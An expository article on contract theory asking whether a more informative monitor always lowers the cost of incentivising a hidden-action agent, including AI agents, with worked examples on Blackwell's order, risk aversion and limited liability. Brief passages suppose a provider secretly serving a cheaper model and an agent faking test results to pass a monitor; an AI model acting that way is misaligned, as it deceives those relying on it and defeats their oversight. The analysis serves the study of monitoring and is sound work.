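# Does a more informative monitor always make an AI agent cheaper to incentivise? Limited liability, risk aversion and Blackwell's order

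## What do "monitor", "incentive cost" and "more informative" mean?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants work done and another party, the agent, does it out of the principal's sight. Careful work takes effort the agent would rather avoid. The principal would pay for care but cannot see it, so it cannot tie pay directly to care. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action. The principal usually has noisy evidence, such as a test result or an inspection report, and can tie pay to that instead. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmstrom noted that watching an agent completely is generally impossible or too expensive, and asked when imperfect evidence about the agent's action improves a contract.

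A related question is whether good work becomes cheaper to obtain when the principal replaces its source of evidence with a better one. In the standard model, a better source never raises the cost, but it does not always lower it. Where the model's assumptions fail, a better source can raise the cost. These claims need an exact definition of "better", which the statistician David Blackwell supplied in the early 1950s.

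The phrase "AI agent" can refer to three different arrangements with this structure. In the first, a company sells the output of its models and can secretly serve a cheaper model than the customer wants. The agent is then the company, and the model is its tool. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In the second, a developer trains a model on a reward signal, a number that scores the model's behaviour, and the score takes the place of money. In the third, a model has goals of its own and people promise to pay it for cooperating, as Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes.

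### The hidden-action model

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the model for any finite number of actions. Two are enough to see how it works: careful work, which costs the agent 1, and careless work, which costs it 0. The moves come in this order:

1. The principal announces a payment rule, also called a contract, which fixes a payment for every signal that might turn up.
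2. The agent accepts, or leaves for its outside option, the best it could get elsewhere.
3. An agent that accepts chooses careful or careless work, unseen, and bears the cost.
4. A signal appears, with probabilities that depend on the agent's choice.
5. The principal pays what the rule fixes for that signal.

Step 5 assumes the principal can commit in advance to the payment rule. When the signal arrives, the work is already done, and the principal would rather keep its money. If the agent dislikes uncertain pay, both sides would also gain at that point from replacing the uncertain payment with a sure one (Stole, 1993, *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*). An agent that expected this change would have no reason to take care. The signal must also be verifiable, so that someone can enforce a contract based on it. Both sides also know the effort costs, the probabilities and the agent's attitude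 to risk when they agree terms.

Write p(s) for the probability of signal s under careful work, q(s) for its probability under careless work, and t(s) for the payment that follows it. Let u(t) be what a payment of t is worth to the agent, with u(0) = 0. The agent chooses careful work if that leaves it at least as well off as careless work:

Σ p(s) u(t(s)) − 1 ≥ Σ q(s) u(t(s)).

This is the incentive constraint. The inequality is weak because, by convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues defend this convention by arguing that a tiny change in the payments would make the agent strictly prefer that action.

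Suppose a test passes careful work with probability 0.8 and careless work with probability 0.4. The agent is risk-neutral, and its effort cost is 1 for careful work and 0 for careless work. With a bonus of 2 for a pass, the agent gets an average of 0.6 from careful work, after subtracting the effort cost, and 0.8 from careless work, so it chooses careless work. With a bonus of 3, it gets 1.4 from careful work and 1.2 from careless work, so it chooses careful work.

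The agent also has to be willing to take the job at all. The participation constraint is

Σ p(s) u(t(s)) − 1 ≥ U₀,

where U₀ is the value of the outside option. Take U₀ to be 0 in the running example.

Many versions of the model add limited liability, which is a floor on payments. The floor is usually zero, so t(s) ≥ 0 for every signal s and the principal cannot fine the agent. If careless work takes no effort, the agent can then always get at least 0 by working carelessly. When its outside option is also 0, any payment rule that meets the incentive constraint meets the participation constraint too.

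The shape of u reflects the agent's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent cares only about its average payment, so u(t) = t. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average, and its u flattens out as payments grow. Forethought gives the example of an AI that prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble averages $50, but the AI values it at less than $40. An employer that paid the AI with this gamble would spend, on average, more than $10 to compensate it for the uncertainty, and this extra expected payment is called the risk premium.

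The formulas subtract the effort cost from u(t), which amounts to assuming that working harder does not change how the agent feels about risk.

### Incentive cost and first-best cost

The incentive cost of careful work is the smallest expected payment, Σ p(s) t(s), among all payment rules that satisfy the constraints. The probabilities p(s) are those under careful work, because the agent works carefully when the rule succeeds.

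Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, made this quantity central by studying the best way to bring about one given action. The principal can then weigh each action's benefit against its incentive cost and choose the best action. The quality of the evidence affects only the incentive cost, so it is enough to hold the action fixed at careful work and ask how that cost changes with the source of evidence.

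The benchmark is the first-best cost, which is what the principal would pay for careful work if the principal could observe it directly. The principal would then offer a fixed sum w for careful work and nothing otherwise. This sum only has to cover the agent's effort and outside option, so u(w) = 1 + U₀. For a risk-neutral agent with an outside option of 0, the first-best cost is 1.

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, splits the principal's total cost into the first-best cost and an agency cost, which is the extra expense of not seeing the agent's action. Better evidence cannot change the first-best cost, so it can only save money by reducing the agency cost.

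That extra has two possible sources in the model. Under limited liability, the principal can motivate only with rewards, which may come to more than the agent needed to accept the job. The amount the agent gets above its effort cost and outside option is its rent. If the agent is risk-averse, the principal may also have to pay a risk premium, because pay that depends on a noisy signal is uncertain. Without limited liability or risk aversion, the extra is zero for any action the principal can motivate using the evidence.

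If the agent's choice between careful and careless work doesn't affect the probability of any signal, every payment rule pays the same on average for both. The agent then has no reason to take on the cost of 1 for careful work, so no payment rule can induce it and the incentive cost is infinite.

### Four monitors

A monitor is a source of signals whose probabilities depend on the agent's hidden action. It is nothing more than a table of probabilities, with a row for each action, a column for each signal, and rows that sum to one. The test in the bonus example is the coarse test:

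| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Careless work | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Statisticians call such a table an experiment. Xia's tables differ slightly in having a row for each true outcome of the work, which depends on the action. Putting the actions in the rows leaves out the outcomes.

How much a signal reveals depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under careful work divided by its probability under careless work. Holmström (2016) explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that a ratio above 1 is evidence of high effort and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. A coarse pass has a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a coarse failure has a ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

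Higher output can be weaker evidence of high effort. In Stole's example, low, middling and high output have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. The ratios of the high-effort to the low-effort probabilities are 0.8, 0.25 and 5. Middling output is therefore stronger evidence of low effort than low output is, and a principal that wants high effort should punish it more.

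Three other monitors improve on the coarse test, each in its own way. The sharper test still has only a pass and a failure but makes fewer mistakes. Graded failures keeps the coarse pass exactly as it was and sorts the failures into mild and severe. Graded passes leaves the failures alone and sorts the passes into distinguished and plain. With the signals running down the page, the numbers are:

| Monitor | Signal | Careful | Careless | Likelihood ratio |
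|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse test | Pass | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| | Fail | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Sharper test | Pass | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| | Fail | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| Graded failures | Pass | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| | Mild failure | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| | Severe failure | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| Graded passes | Distinguished pass | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| | Plain pass | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| | Fail | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

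Every probability in the table is above zero, so no result from these four monitors proves that the agent slacked. Even a severe failure happens to one careful agent in twenty. Holmström discusses a different case, in which some results are impossible for an agent that works as agreed. A principal who sees one of those results knows that the agent slacked. The principal can therefore threaten a severe punishment that an honest agent never has to fear, and so get the work at the first-best cost.

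### Garbling

Monitor B is a garbling of monitor A if someone who sees only A's signal, and not the action behind it, could use it to produce B's signal, possibly with some added randomness. B's table is then A's table multiplied by a second table, which gives the probabilities of B's signals for each of A's signals.

Merging two results blurs either graded monitor into the coarse test, with no randomisation needed. With graded failures, reporting both kinds as "fail" gives a failure probability of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 for careful work and 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 for careless work, as in the coarse test. With graded passes, merging distinguished and plain gives a pass probability of 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 for careful work and 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40 for careless work, which also matches the coarse test.

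To imitate the coarse test using the sharper one, the clerk who records the results has to randomise. Suppose the clerk writes "pass" with probability x after a real pass and with probability y after a real failure. To match the coarse test, careful work must pass with probability 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8 and careless work with probability 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.4. The solution is x = 6/7 and y = 2/7. Both lie between 0 and 1, so they are valid probabilities, and the coarse test is a garbling of the sharper test.

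Blurring does not work in the other direction. The likelihood ratio of any blurred signal is a weighted average of the ratios that went into it. The coarse test's ratios are 2 and 1/3, so blurring it can only produce ratios between 1/3 and 2, never 4.5, 8 or 0.125.

A principal can also garble evidence it already holds. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) describes the signals a designer can make public as exactly the garblings of its raw monitoring evidence.

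### Blackwell's order

One monitor is Blackwell more informative than another when the second is a garbling of the first. In this sense, the sharper test, graded failures and graded passes are each more informative than the coarse test.

This definition matters because it matches a more practical idea of better information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used "more informative" for the practical idea and "sufficient" for the relation between a monitor and its garbling. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker could achieve with the first any results it could achieve with the second. It is easy to show that a sufficient signal is more informative in this sense, because someone who has it can blur it privately and act on the blurred version. The converse is harder to prove. It says that if everybody does at least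 as well with one signal as with another, whatever they are deciding, then some blurring rule must turn the first into the second. In 1951 Blackwell proved this for two hypotheses and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the extension to any finite number of outcomes, gives a new proof and drops the finiteness restriction. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* is a modern treatment with worked tables.

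The 1951 paper also has a quick check for comparing two tests with two outcomes each. If careful and careless work are equally likely beforehand, one test is more informative than the other exactly when it gives a higher probability of careful work after a pass and a lower one after a failure. The coarse test gives 2/3 after a pass and 1/4 after a failure, while the sharper test gives 9/11 and 1/9, so the sharper test is more informative.

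A more informative monitor lets a decision-maker do "at least as well", but it only does better if the extra information can change the decision. Suppose someone has to guess whether the work was careful, starting from even odds. The guess is right 70% of the time with the coarse test and 85% with the sharper test. With either of the graded monitors it is still right 70% of the time, because the grades never change the best guess. If the guesser starts out 80% confident of care, the coarse test is useless, since care remains more likely than not even after a failure. Always guessing "careful" is then right 80% of the time. The graded failures monitor raises this to 84%, because a severe failure changes the best guess, while the graded passes monitor adds nothing. If the guesser instead starts out 80% confident of carelessness, the graded passes monitor raises accuracy to 84% and the graded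 failures monitor adds nothing.

The order also doesn't rank every pair of monitors. Graded passes has a signal with a ratio of 8, which blurring graded failures can't produce, and graded failures has a signal with a ratio of 0.125, which blurring graded passes can't produce, so neither monitor is more informative than the other.

Blackwell's decision-makers use a signal to learn about something that is already fixed. But a principal whose payment rule works already knows, before any signal arrives, that the agent chose careful work. Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract still rewards and punishes as though the principal were inferring the action from the evidence. The monitor is useful because it changes what the agent expects to be paid for each choice. Blackwell's theorem about guessing therefore does not settle how a more informative monitor affects the incentive cost.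 Xia credits Grossman and Hart with showing that Blackwell's order is enough to rank monitors by cost as well, provided the agent's effort does not alter its attitude to risk.

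## Why does a more informative monitor never cost more in the standard model?

A principal that switches to a more informative monitor can keep using its old contract. It adds random noise to the new signal so that, whatever the agent does, the result has the same probabilities as the old signal, and then pays what the old contract promised for that result. The agent has the same prospects as before, so it makes the same choice and costs the same. If the principal can find a better use for the new signal, the cost falls.

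### Copying the old contract

With the coarse test, a bonus of 3 for a pass was enough to make the risk-neutral agent work carefully. The principal can instead buy the sharper test and have the clerk blur its results as before, writing "pass" after 6/7 of real passes and 2/7 of real failures. If the principal pays 3 whenever the clerk writes "pass", average pay is 2.4 for careful work and 1.2 for careless work, the same as with the coarse test.

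The general argument has the same form. Let the new monitor give signal s with probability p(s) under careful work, and let the old one give signal r with probability p′(r). Write g(r|s) for the probability that the blurring rule turns s into r, so that p′(r) = Σₛ p(s) g(r|s). The old contract pays t′(r). If the principal blurs the new signal and pays t′ on the result, careful work gives the agent an expected utility from pay of

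Σₛ p(s) Σᵣ g(r|s) u(t′(r)) = Σᵣ p′(r) u(t′(r)),

which is what it got before. Because g does not depend on what the agent did, the same line holds for careless work and for any other action, with that action's probabilities in place of p. Both constraints therefore hold under the new monitor if they held under the old one. Putting t′(r) in place of u(t′(r)) shows that the expected payment is the same too.

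The principal can copy any contract in this way, including the cheapest one, so the incentive cost is no higher under the new monitor than under the old one. If no contract based on the old monitor could induce careful work, the old cost was infinite, so the new cost cannot be higher.

Xia bases a method of comparison on the fact behind this argument, which is that a contract influences the agent only through the expected utility it attaches to each action the agent might take or outcome it might bring about. Two contracts that attach the same expected utilities lead to the same choice, no matter how much their monitors differ.

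### Replacing the lottery with a sure payment

The copied contract has the clerk draw lots, which is unnecessary once the principal has the sharper test. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can instead pay the average of each lottery, about 2.57 after a real pass and 0.86 after a real failure. Expected pay is still 2.4, and the agent's incentives are the same.

With a risk-averse agent the principal can do better. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure payment that the agent values exactly as much as the lottery. For each new signal s, let the principal pay the certainty equivalent c(s), defined by

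u(c(s)) = Σᵣ g(r|s) u(t′(r)).

Every action gives the agent the same expected utility as before, so its incentives are unchanged. Because the agent is risk-averse, u is concave, and Jensen's inequality implies that the sure payment c(s) is at most the lottery's average, so c(s) ≤ Σᵣ g(r|s) t′(r) for every signal s. The expected payment therefore falls or stays the same.

Suppose the agent values a payment of t at √t, and the coarse-test bonus is 9, which the agent values at 3. The expected payment for careful work is 7.2. Under the copied contract, a real pass gives the agent a 6/7 chance of 9, which averages 7.71 but has a certainty equivalent of 6.61. A real failure gives a 2/7 chance of 9, which averages 2.57 but has a certainty equivalent of 0.73. Paying 6.61 and 0.73 outright costs the principal 6.02 on average, and the agent values careful and careless work exactly as it did under the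 coarse test. This contract is still based on the one for the coarse test, and the cheapest contract for the sharper test can cost even less.

Laffont and Martimort (2001) give the same proof in terms of utilities in *The Theory of Incentives I*. They average the old utilities with the blurring probabilities, check that the two constraints still hold, and apply Jensen's inequality to the function that gives the payment needed to deliver each utility.

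Replacing the lotteries with sure payments relies on the agent's attitude to risk not depending on its action. Otherwise, a sure payment worth as much as the lottery to a careful agent might be worth more than the lottery to a careless one, and the swap would weaken the incentive to take care. The copying step does not need this assumption because it keeps the lottery, so every action leads to the same payments with the same probabilities as before.

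### Floors and caps on pay

A certainty equivalent always lies between the smallest and largest payments in its lottery. In the example, 0.73 and 6.61 both lie between 0 and 9. If the old contract has no fines, neither does the new one, so the result still holds under limited liability. It also holds if the principal's payments are capped.

Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, proves a version of the result with both a floor and a cap on payments. Chen lets the principal pay by lottery, so the result holds even if the agent is not risk-averse. If the agent prefers a gamble to its average payment, the principal can keep the gamble in the contract. The agent can also randomise among its actions, but the copying argument still works because a contract that preserves the value of every action also preserves the value of every mixture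 of them.

### Who showed what

This result comes from three papers that proved different things. In 1979, Holmstrom considered adding a second signal to a contract based on the financial outcome of the work, rather than comparing two arbitrary monitors. He proved that adding the signal can make both sides strictly better off exactly when it carries information about the agent's action that the outcome does not. To show that an uninformative signal is worthless, he replaced payments that vary with it by their certainty equivalents, as above.

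In *Information and Incentives*, Gjesdal (1982) ranked whole information systems in a model where the principal uses them both to share risk and to provide incentives. When the agent's preferences are additive in money and action, he obtained a ranking that generalises Blackwell's and holds whatever the details of the problem. He also showed that Blackwell's ranking can fail when the agent's attitude to risk depends on its action.

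Grossman and Hart treated the search for the cheapest contract as a convex minimisation problem that accounts for every alternative action. Most earlier analyses, including Holmstrom's, required only that the agent could not gain from a small change in effort, a shortcut that James Mirrlees had shown is not valid in general. Laffont and Martimort credit the cost comparison between a monitor and its garbling jointly to Gjesdal and to Grossman and Hart.

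### "Never dearer" and "strictly cheaper"

The copying argument proves only that the cost does not rise. If the agent is risk-neutral and the principal can fine it without limit, incentivising it with the coarse test already costs the first-best amount, so a better monitor can't save anything. In other cases, whether a better monitor strictly lowers the cost depends on the agent and on how the monitor is better.

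For a strictly risk-averse agent, the sharper test is always strictly cheaper than the coarse test. Any contract that induces care with the coarse test must pay different amounts for a pass and a failure. Copying that contract to the sharper test therefore makes the agent's pay random after either result, and replacing each random payment with its certainty equivalent saves money.

That reasoning does not establish a saving for the two graded monitors, because the principal can copy a coarse-test contract by ignoring the grades, which involves no lottery. Any saving has to come from using the grades, and Holmstrom's proof shows how to find one.

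With graded failures and a risk-averse agent, the principal can start from the cheapest coarse-test contract, which pays the same for both kinds of failure. It can then raise the payment for a mild failure so that it is worth a small amount ε more to the agent, and cut the payment for a severe failure so that it is worth 3ε less. A careful agent has a mild failure with probability 0.15 and a severe one with probability 0.05, so its expected utility does not change. A careless agent has them with probabilities 0.20 and 0.40, so its expected utility changes by 0.20ε − 0.40 × 3ε = −ε. Because carelessness is now less attractive, the principal can narrow the gap between the pay for a pass and the pay for a failure, which reduces the agent's risk and therefore the risk premium.

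Even a very noisy signal has some value if it is informative and free. Holmstrom argues that a small enough adjustment to pay adds almost no risk. In the example, the cost of the extra risk shrinks with the square of ε, while the gain in incentives shrinks only in proportion to ε, so the gain is larger when ε is small enough.

The adjustment requires the principal to pay less for severe failures than the current payment for failure. If that payment is already at the minimum limited liability allows, the principal cannot cut it further, and the saving may disappear. The grades must also be informative. If the clerk sorted failures into "mild" and "severe" by tossing a coin, both grades would have the coarse failure's likelihood ratio of 1/3 and the principal would gain nothing. When the agent has several alternatives, even an informative signal may be worthless, because it may only help detect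 an action the agent was not tempted to take.

### What the proof assumes

- One blurring rule has to work for every action open to the agent, not just for careful and careless work. Suppose the agent could also fake its results, so that they passed the sharper test as often as careful work but the coarse test no more often than careless work. The copied contract would then reward faking as well as it rewards care. With this third action available, the sharper test is no longer Blackwell more informative.
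- The contract is as enforceable, and the principal as bound by its promises, under the new monitor as under the old one. If the principal pays by lottery, someone also has to be able to check that the clerk drew the lots honestly. Sure payments avoid that difficulty.
- Both sides know how accurate the monitor is. Silvers (2006), in *The Value of Information in an Agency Model with Moral Hazard*, studies a principal that knows more about this than the agent does, and finds that better knowledge can then make the principal worse off.
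- The agent acts before it sees the signal. An agent that saw the signal first could adjust its effort to it, and a more informative signal would give it more ways to do so.
- The monitor is free, or at least no more expensive than the old one. When information is costly, Holmstrom points out, the principal can investigate only after a bad outcome, or only at random, and still learn something useful.
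- The principal sets the payments afresh. If it moves from the coarse test to the sharper test and keeps the bonus of 3 for a pass, a careful agent passes more often and expected pay rises from 2.4 to 2.7. Even setting payments afresh may not help if the principal considers only simple contracts. Holmstrom warns that an informative signal may bring no improvement within a restricted class, such as contracts in which pay rises in a straight line.

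The last assumption is easy to overlook in practice. The theorem compares the cheapest contract for one monitor with the cheapest contract for the other, so installing a better monitor without changing the pay scheme can still raise costs.

### Cost, profit and the agent's own payoff

So far we have assumed that the principal wants to induce careful work. When the principal also chooses which action to induce, a more informative monitor does not raise the incentive cost of any action, so the principal's profit cannot fall. This assumes that the monitor does not change the value of the work. Silvers makes this assumption explicit by giving each action the same expected revenue under both monitors.

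Neither the agent's payoff nor its effort has to move in the same direction as the principal's profit. For example, suppose the principal cannot fine a risk-neutral agent, and the agent has a third option, half-hearted work, which passes the coarse test with probability 0.4, just as careless work does. The principal then adds a work log that shows for certain whether the agent did anything beyond careless work. The test and the log together are more informative than the test alone, since the principal could always ignore the log.

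| | Careless | Half-hearted | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort cost | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value to the principal | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Incentive cost with the test alone | 0 | infinite | 2 |
| Incentive cost with the test and the log | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

With the test alone, the principal cannot induce half-hearted work, because the test does not distinguish it from careless work. To induce careful work, the principal must pay a bonus of 2.5 for a pass, which costs 2 on average. The principal then makes 0.5, and the agent keeps 1 after its effort cost.

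Adding the log makes careful work cheaper, because a bonus of 2, paid only when the agent passes and the log shows work, is now enough. But half-hearted work now costs only 0.2, and the principal makes 1.3 from it, compared with 0.9 from careful work. The principal therefore pays for half-hearted work instead, and the agent puts in less effort than before. The principal's profit rises from 0.5 to 1.3, while the agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so their combined payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

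A better monitor can also raise effort. When the agent can only work carefully or carelessly, the principal can get careless work for free under any monitor, so a better monitor may lead the principal to start paying for careful work but never to stop. The agent may gain if the principal starts, because it was paid nothing before and may now collect a rent.

*Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the agent's payoff can depend on the monitor. In its model, a planner chooses the monitor, and the principal then chooses its best contract. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the planner can bring about almost any division of the gains from an action, provided the agent gets at least zero and the principal gets at least as much as it would by paying a flat wage for the least costly work or by doing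 without the agent.

In a simple case of their construction, careful work costs the agent 1 and careless work costs 0. Careful work always passes the test, and the planner decides how often careless work passes too. If careless work passes half the time, the principal has to offer a bonus of 2 for passing to get careful work, and the agent keeps 1 after its effort cost. If careless work passes three-quarters of the time, the bonus has to be 4 and the agent keeps 3. The agent therefore prefers the less informative test, up to the point where the bonus exceeds the extra value of careful work and the principal stops paying for it.

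## What does a better monitor save when the agent is risk-neutral?

In the last example, the agent kept a profit because the principal could reward it but not fine it. If the principal can fine a risk-neutral agent as heavily as it likes, the profit disappears, and so does any saving from a better test.

### Unlimited fines

With the coarse test, the principal can pay the agent 1.5 for a pass and fine it 1 for a failure. A careful agent gets 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 on average, which just covers its effort. A careless agent gets 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 on average, so slacking is no better. The agent takes the job and works carefully, and the principal spends 1 on average, the first-best cost.

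The same method works for any test that careful work passes more often than careless work. If careful work passes with probability p and careless work with probability q, the principal can pay (1 − q)/(p − q) for a pass and charge q/(p − q) for a failure. The agent then receives 1 on average for careful work and 0 for careless work. For the sharper test, the bonus is 1.14 and the fine is 0.29. With either graded monitor, the principal can ignore the grades and reuse the coarse-test contract. The expected payment for careful work is therefore exactly 1 under all four monitors.

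Even a nearly useless test can give a risk-neutral agent an incentive to work carefully. If careful work passes 51% of the time and careless work 50%, a bonus of 50 for passing and a fine of 50 for failing leave a careful agent with 1 on average. A noisier test needs larger bonuses and fines, but a risk-neutral agent cares only about the average payment.

A better monitor can narrow the gap between the payments for a pass and a failure. With the sharper test, the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 1.43. *Elicitability* (2025) proves in general that a more informative monitor can create the same incentives without widening the range of payments. A smaller gap is useful if the agent might be unable to pay a large fine, but it doesn't change what the principal spends on average.

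Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010), in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, give a short proof that, with any number of actions, the cheapest contract for an action leaves the agent with no more than its outside option. If it left the agent with more, the principal could subtract the same small sum from every payment. The agent's expected pay would fall by the same amount whichever action it took, so it would make the same choice and the principal would save money.

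The proof assumes that some contract can induce the action. A better monitor can still help when no contract could induce it before, as the work log did for half-hearted work in the earlier example. According to Xia, this is the only saving possible in this setting, so comparing monitors by cost means comparing which actions they can induce.

If the principal only wants the largest profit, it may not need a monitor. It can sell the whole project to the agent for a fixed price, and the agent then chooses the best action because it keeps everything the work is worth. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) points out that since new information is worth nothing without limits on payments, adding a limit can only raise its value or leave it at zero.

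### A floor of zero

Now suppose the principal cannot fine the agent, and the agent's outside option is 0. The principal can add 1 to both payments in the coarse-test contract, so that it pays 2.5 for a pass and nothing for a failure. The agent's incentives stay the same, because it gets the extra 1 whatever it does. The principal spends 2 instead of 1, and the extra 1 is the agent's rent.

The principal gets the most incentive per unit of expected pay by paying only for the signal with the highest likelihood ratio, L(s) = p(s)/q(s). Promising one more unit of pay after signal s costs p(s) on average and raises the advantage of careful over careless work by p(s) − q(s). Each unit of expected pay therefore buys an incentive of (p(s) − q(s))/p(s) = 1 − 1/L(s), which increases with L(s).

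The proof takes one line. Let L be the highest likelihood ratio of any signal. If no payment is negative, then

Σ [p(s) − q(s)] t(s) = Σ p(s) t(s) [1 − 1/L(s)] ≤ (1 − 1/L) Σ p(s) t(s).

The left-hand side is the advantage of careful work, which must be at least c, the extra effort it takes. Expected pay must therefore be at least

c / (1 − 1/L),

and the principal reaches this minimum by paying c/(p(s) − q(s)) for the best signal and nothing for any other. The rent is what remains after subtracting c, which comes to c/(L − 1). With c = 1, the four monitors give:

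| Monitor | Highest ratio | Cheapest contract | Expected cost | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse test | 2 | 2.50 for a pass | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Sharper test | 4.5 | 1.43 for a pass | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Graded failures | 2 | 2.50 for a pass | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Graded passes | 8 | 2.86 for a distinguished pass | 1.14 | 0.14 |

The rent equals what a careless agent would collect on average under the same contract. With the coarse test, that is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. A careful agent must do at least as well as a careless one, so the principal can only cut the rent by making the bonus harder to get without effort.

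The graded passes monitor is cheaper than the sharper test, even though the sharper test was better for guessing, from even odds, whether the agent had been careful. A guesser has to make a guess whatever the result, but the principal needs only one result that careful agents are much more likely to get than careless ones. The rarity of that result doesn't affect the cost. If only 0.8% of careful agents and 0.1% of careless agents earned a distinguished pass, the ratio would still be 8 and the cost still 1.14, although the bonus would have to be about 143.

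*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) finds the same switch from fines to pure bonuses when the principal bases pay on a statistical test of how a system behaved under the agent's control. Without a floor on payments, the agent generally pays a fine after a bad result. With a floor of zero, it gets nothing after a bad result, and its bonus after a good one depends on the cost of the extra effort divided by the difference between the probabilities of passing with and without that effort.

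With more than two actions, the signal that best separates careful from careless work may do little to deter some other shortcut. The principal then has to solve a linear program and may need to pay for several signals. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) notes that paying for one signal is still best if that signal has the highest ratio against every alternative. This holds in the earlier test-and-log example. A pass with work shown in the log has a ratio of 2 against half-hearted work, and careful work takes 0.8 more effort, so the formula gives 0.8/(1 − 1/2) = 1.6, the cost found there.

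The rent can also stop the principal from asking for careful work that is worth more than the effort it takes. Suppose careful work is worth 1.5 more than careless work and takes an effort of 1. With the coarse test, the principal would have to pay 2 for careful work, so the principal settles for careless work. With graded passes, careful work costs 1.14 and the principal buys it. Balmaceda and colleagues bound this loss when the principal pays for output itself. With two effort levels and two possible outputs, the best combined payoff for the two parties is at most twice their combined payoff under the principal's chosen contract.

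The agent's interest in the monitor is opposite to the principal's, which is why the agent preferred the less informative test in the earlier planner example. In *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023) study a model in which the agent first chooses how clearly the principal will see the output, and the principal then offers a contract. They find that the agent can do as well as possible with a report with only two results, and that under some conditions it captures everything the extra effort adds, net of the cost of that effort.

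### Why grading failures saves nothing

A severe failure is strong evidence of carelessness, since a careless agent is eight times as likely as a careful one to fail severely. The principal would therefore like to pay less after a severe failure, but the coarse-test contract already pays nothing after any failure, and the floor rules out paying less.

Rewarding mild failures doesn't help either. Careful agents have them 15% of the time and careless agents 20% of the time, so a careless agent would be more likely to receive the payment. The principal would spend more and weaken the incentive to take care. Its best contract still doesn't depend on the grades.

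With a pay floor of zero, even proof of carelessness would not make careful work cheaper. Suppose careful agents never had severe failures, and the pass probabilities stayed at 0.8 and 0.4. Without a floor, the principal could threaten a huge fine for a severe failure, as in Holmström's argument about results that are impossible for an honest agent. With the floor, the best signal is still a pass, with L = 2, and careful work still costs 2. Proof of care would remove the rent. If careless agents never got a distinguished pass, L would be infinite and the cost would fall to 1.

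Grading failures can still save the principal money if one of the grades has a higher ratio than a pass. Suppose some failures were near misses, which happened to 10% of careful agents and only 1% of careless ones. A near miss would have a ratio of 10, so the principal should pay for near misses instead of passes, at an expected cost of 1.11. In the running example, grading failures doesn't help because neither grade has a higher ratio than a pass.

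### When the agent has a good outside option

So far we have assumed that the agent has no better alternative. If it could get utility U₀ elsewhere, the principal would have to pay at least 1 + U₀ on average to attract it. The floor on pay would then matter less, because the principal could hold back part of that pay after a bad result, which has the same effect on incentives as a fine.

Suppose U₀ = 2. With the coarse test, the principal can pay 3.5 for a pass and 1 for a failure. A careful agent gets 3 on average, or 2 after subtracting its effort, and a careless agent also gets 2. The agent accepts the job and works carefully, and no payment is negative. The principal spends 3 on average, which is the first-best cost for this agent, so a better test can't reduce it.

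In general, the incentive cost is 1 plus whichever is larger, the outside option U₀ or the rent 1/(L − 1). If the outside option is the larger of the two, the principal can pay a base amount of U₀ − 1/(L − 1) after every signal and add the usual bonus for the best one. If the rent is larger, the floor gets in the way and the agent earns more than it could elsewhere. The four monitors then cost:

| Monitor | U₀ = 0 | U₀ = 0.5 | U₀ = 1 | U₀ = 2 |
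|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse test | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Sharper test | 1.29 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Graded failures | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Graded passes | 1.14 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Better monitoring therefore saves the most when the agent's outside option is lowest. None of the three improved monitors saves anything once the outside option reaches 1.

Balmaceda and colleagues find the same dividing line in a model where the outside option is always 0 but even careless work takes some effort. The principal has to pay for that basic effort anyway, and if it is large enough, the floor has no effect. The agent's savings can have the same effect as an outside option. If the agent could put down a deposit of 0.5 and lose it after a failure, careful work would cost the principal 1.5 instead of 2 with the coarse test.

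### Which extra signals are worth having?

In the running example, one monitor replaces another. But often the principal already pays for output and is deciding whether to add further evidence, such as an audit. Holmstrom's 1979 result implies that any informative addition is valuable, but his proof assumes that the principal can adjust pay in both directions. In *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) ask how far the result still holds when the agent is risk-neutral and payments can't go below zero.

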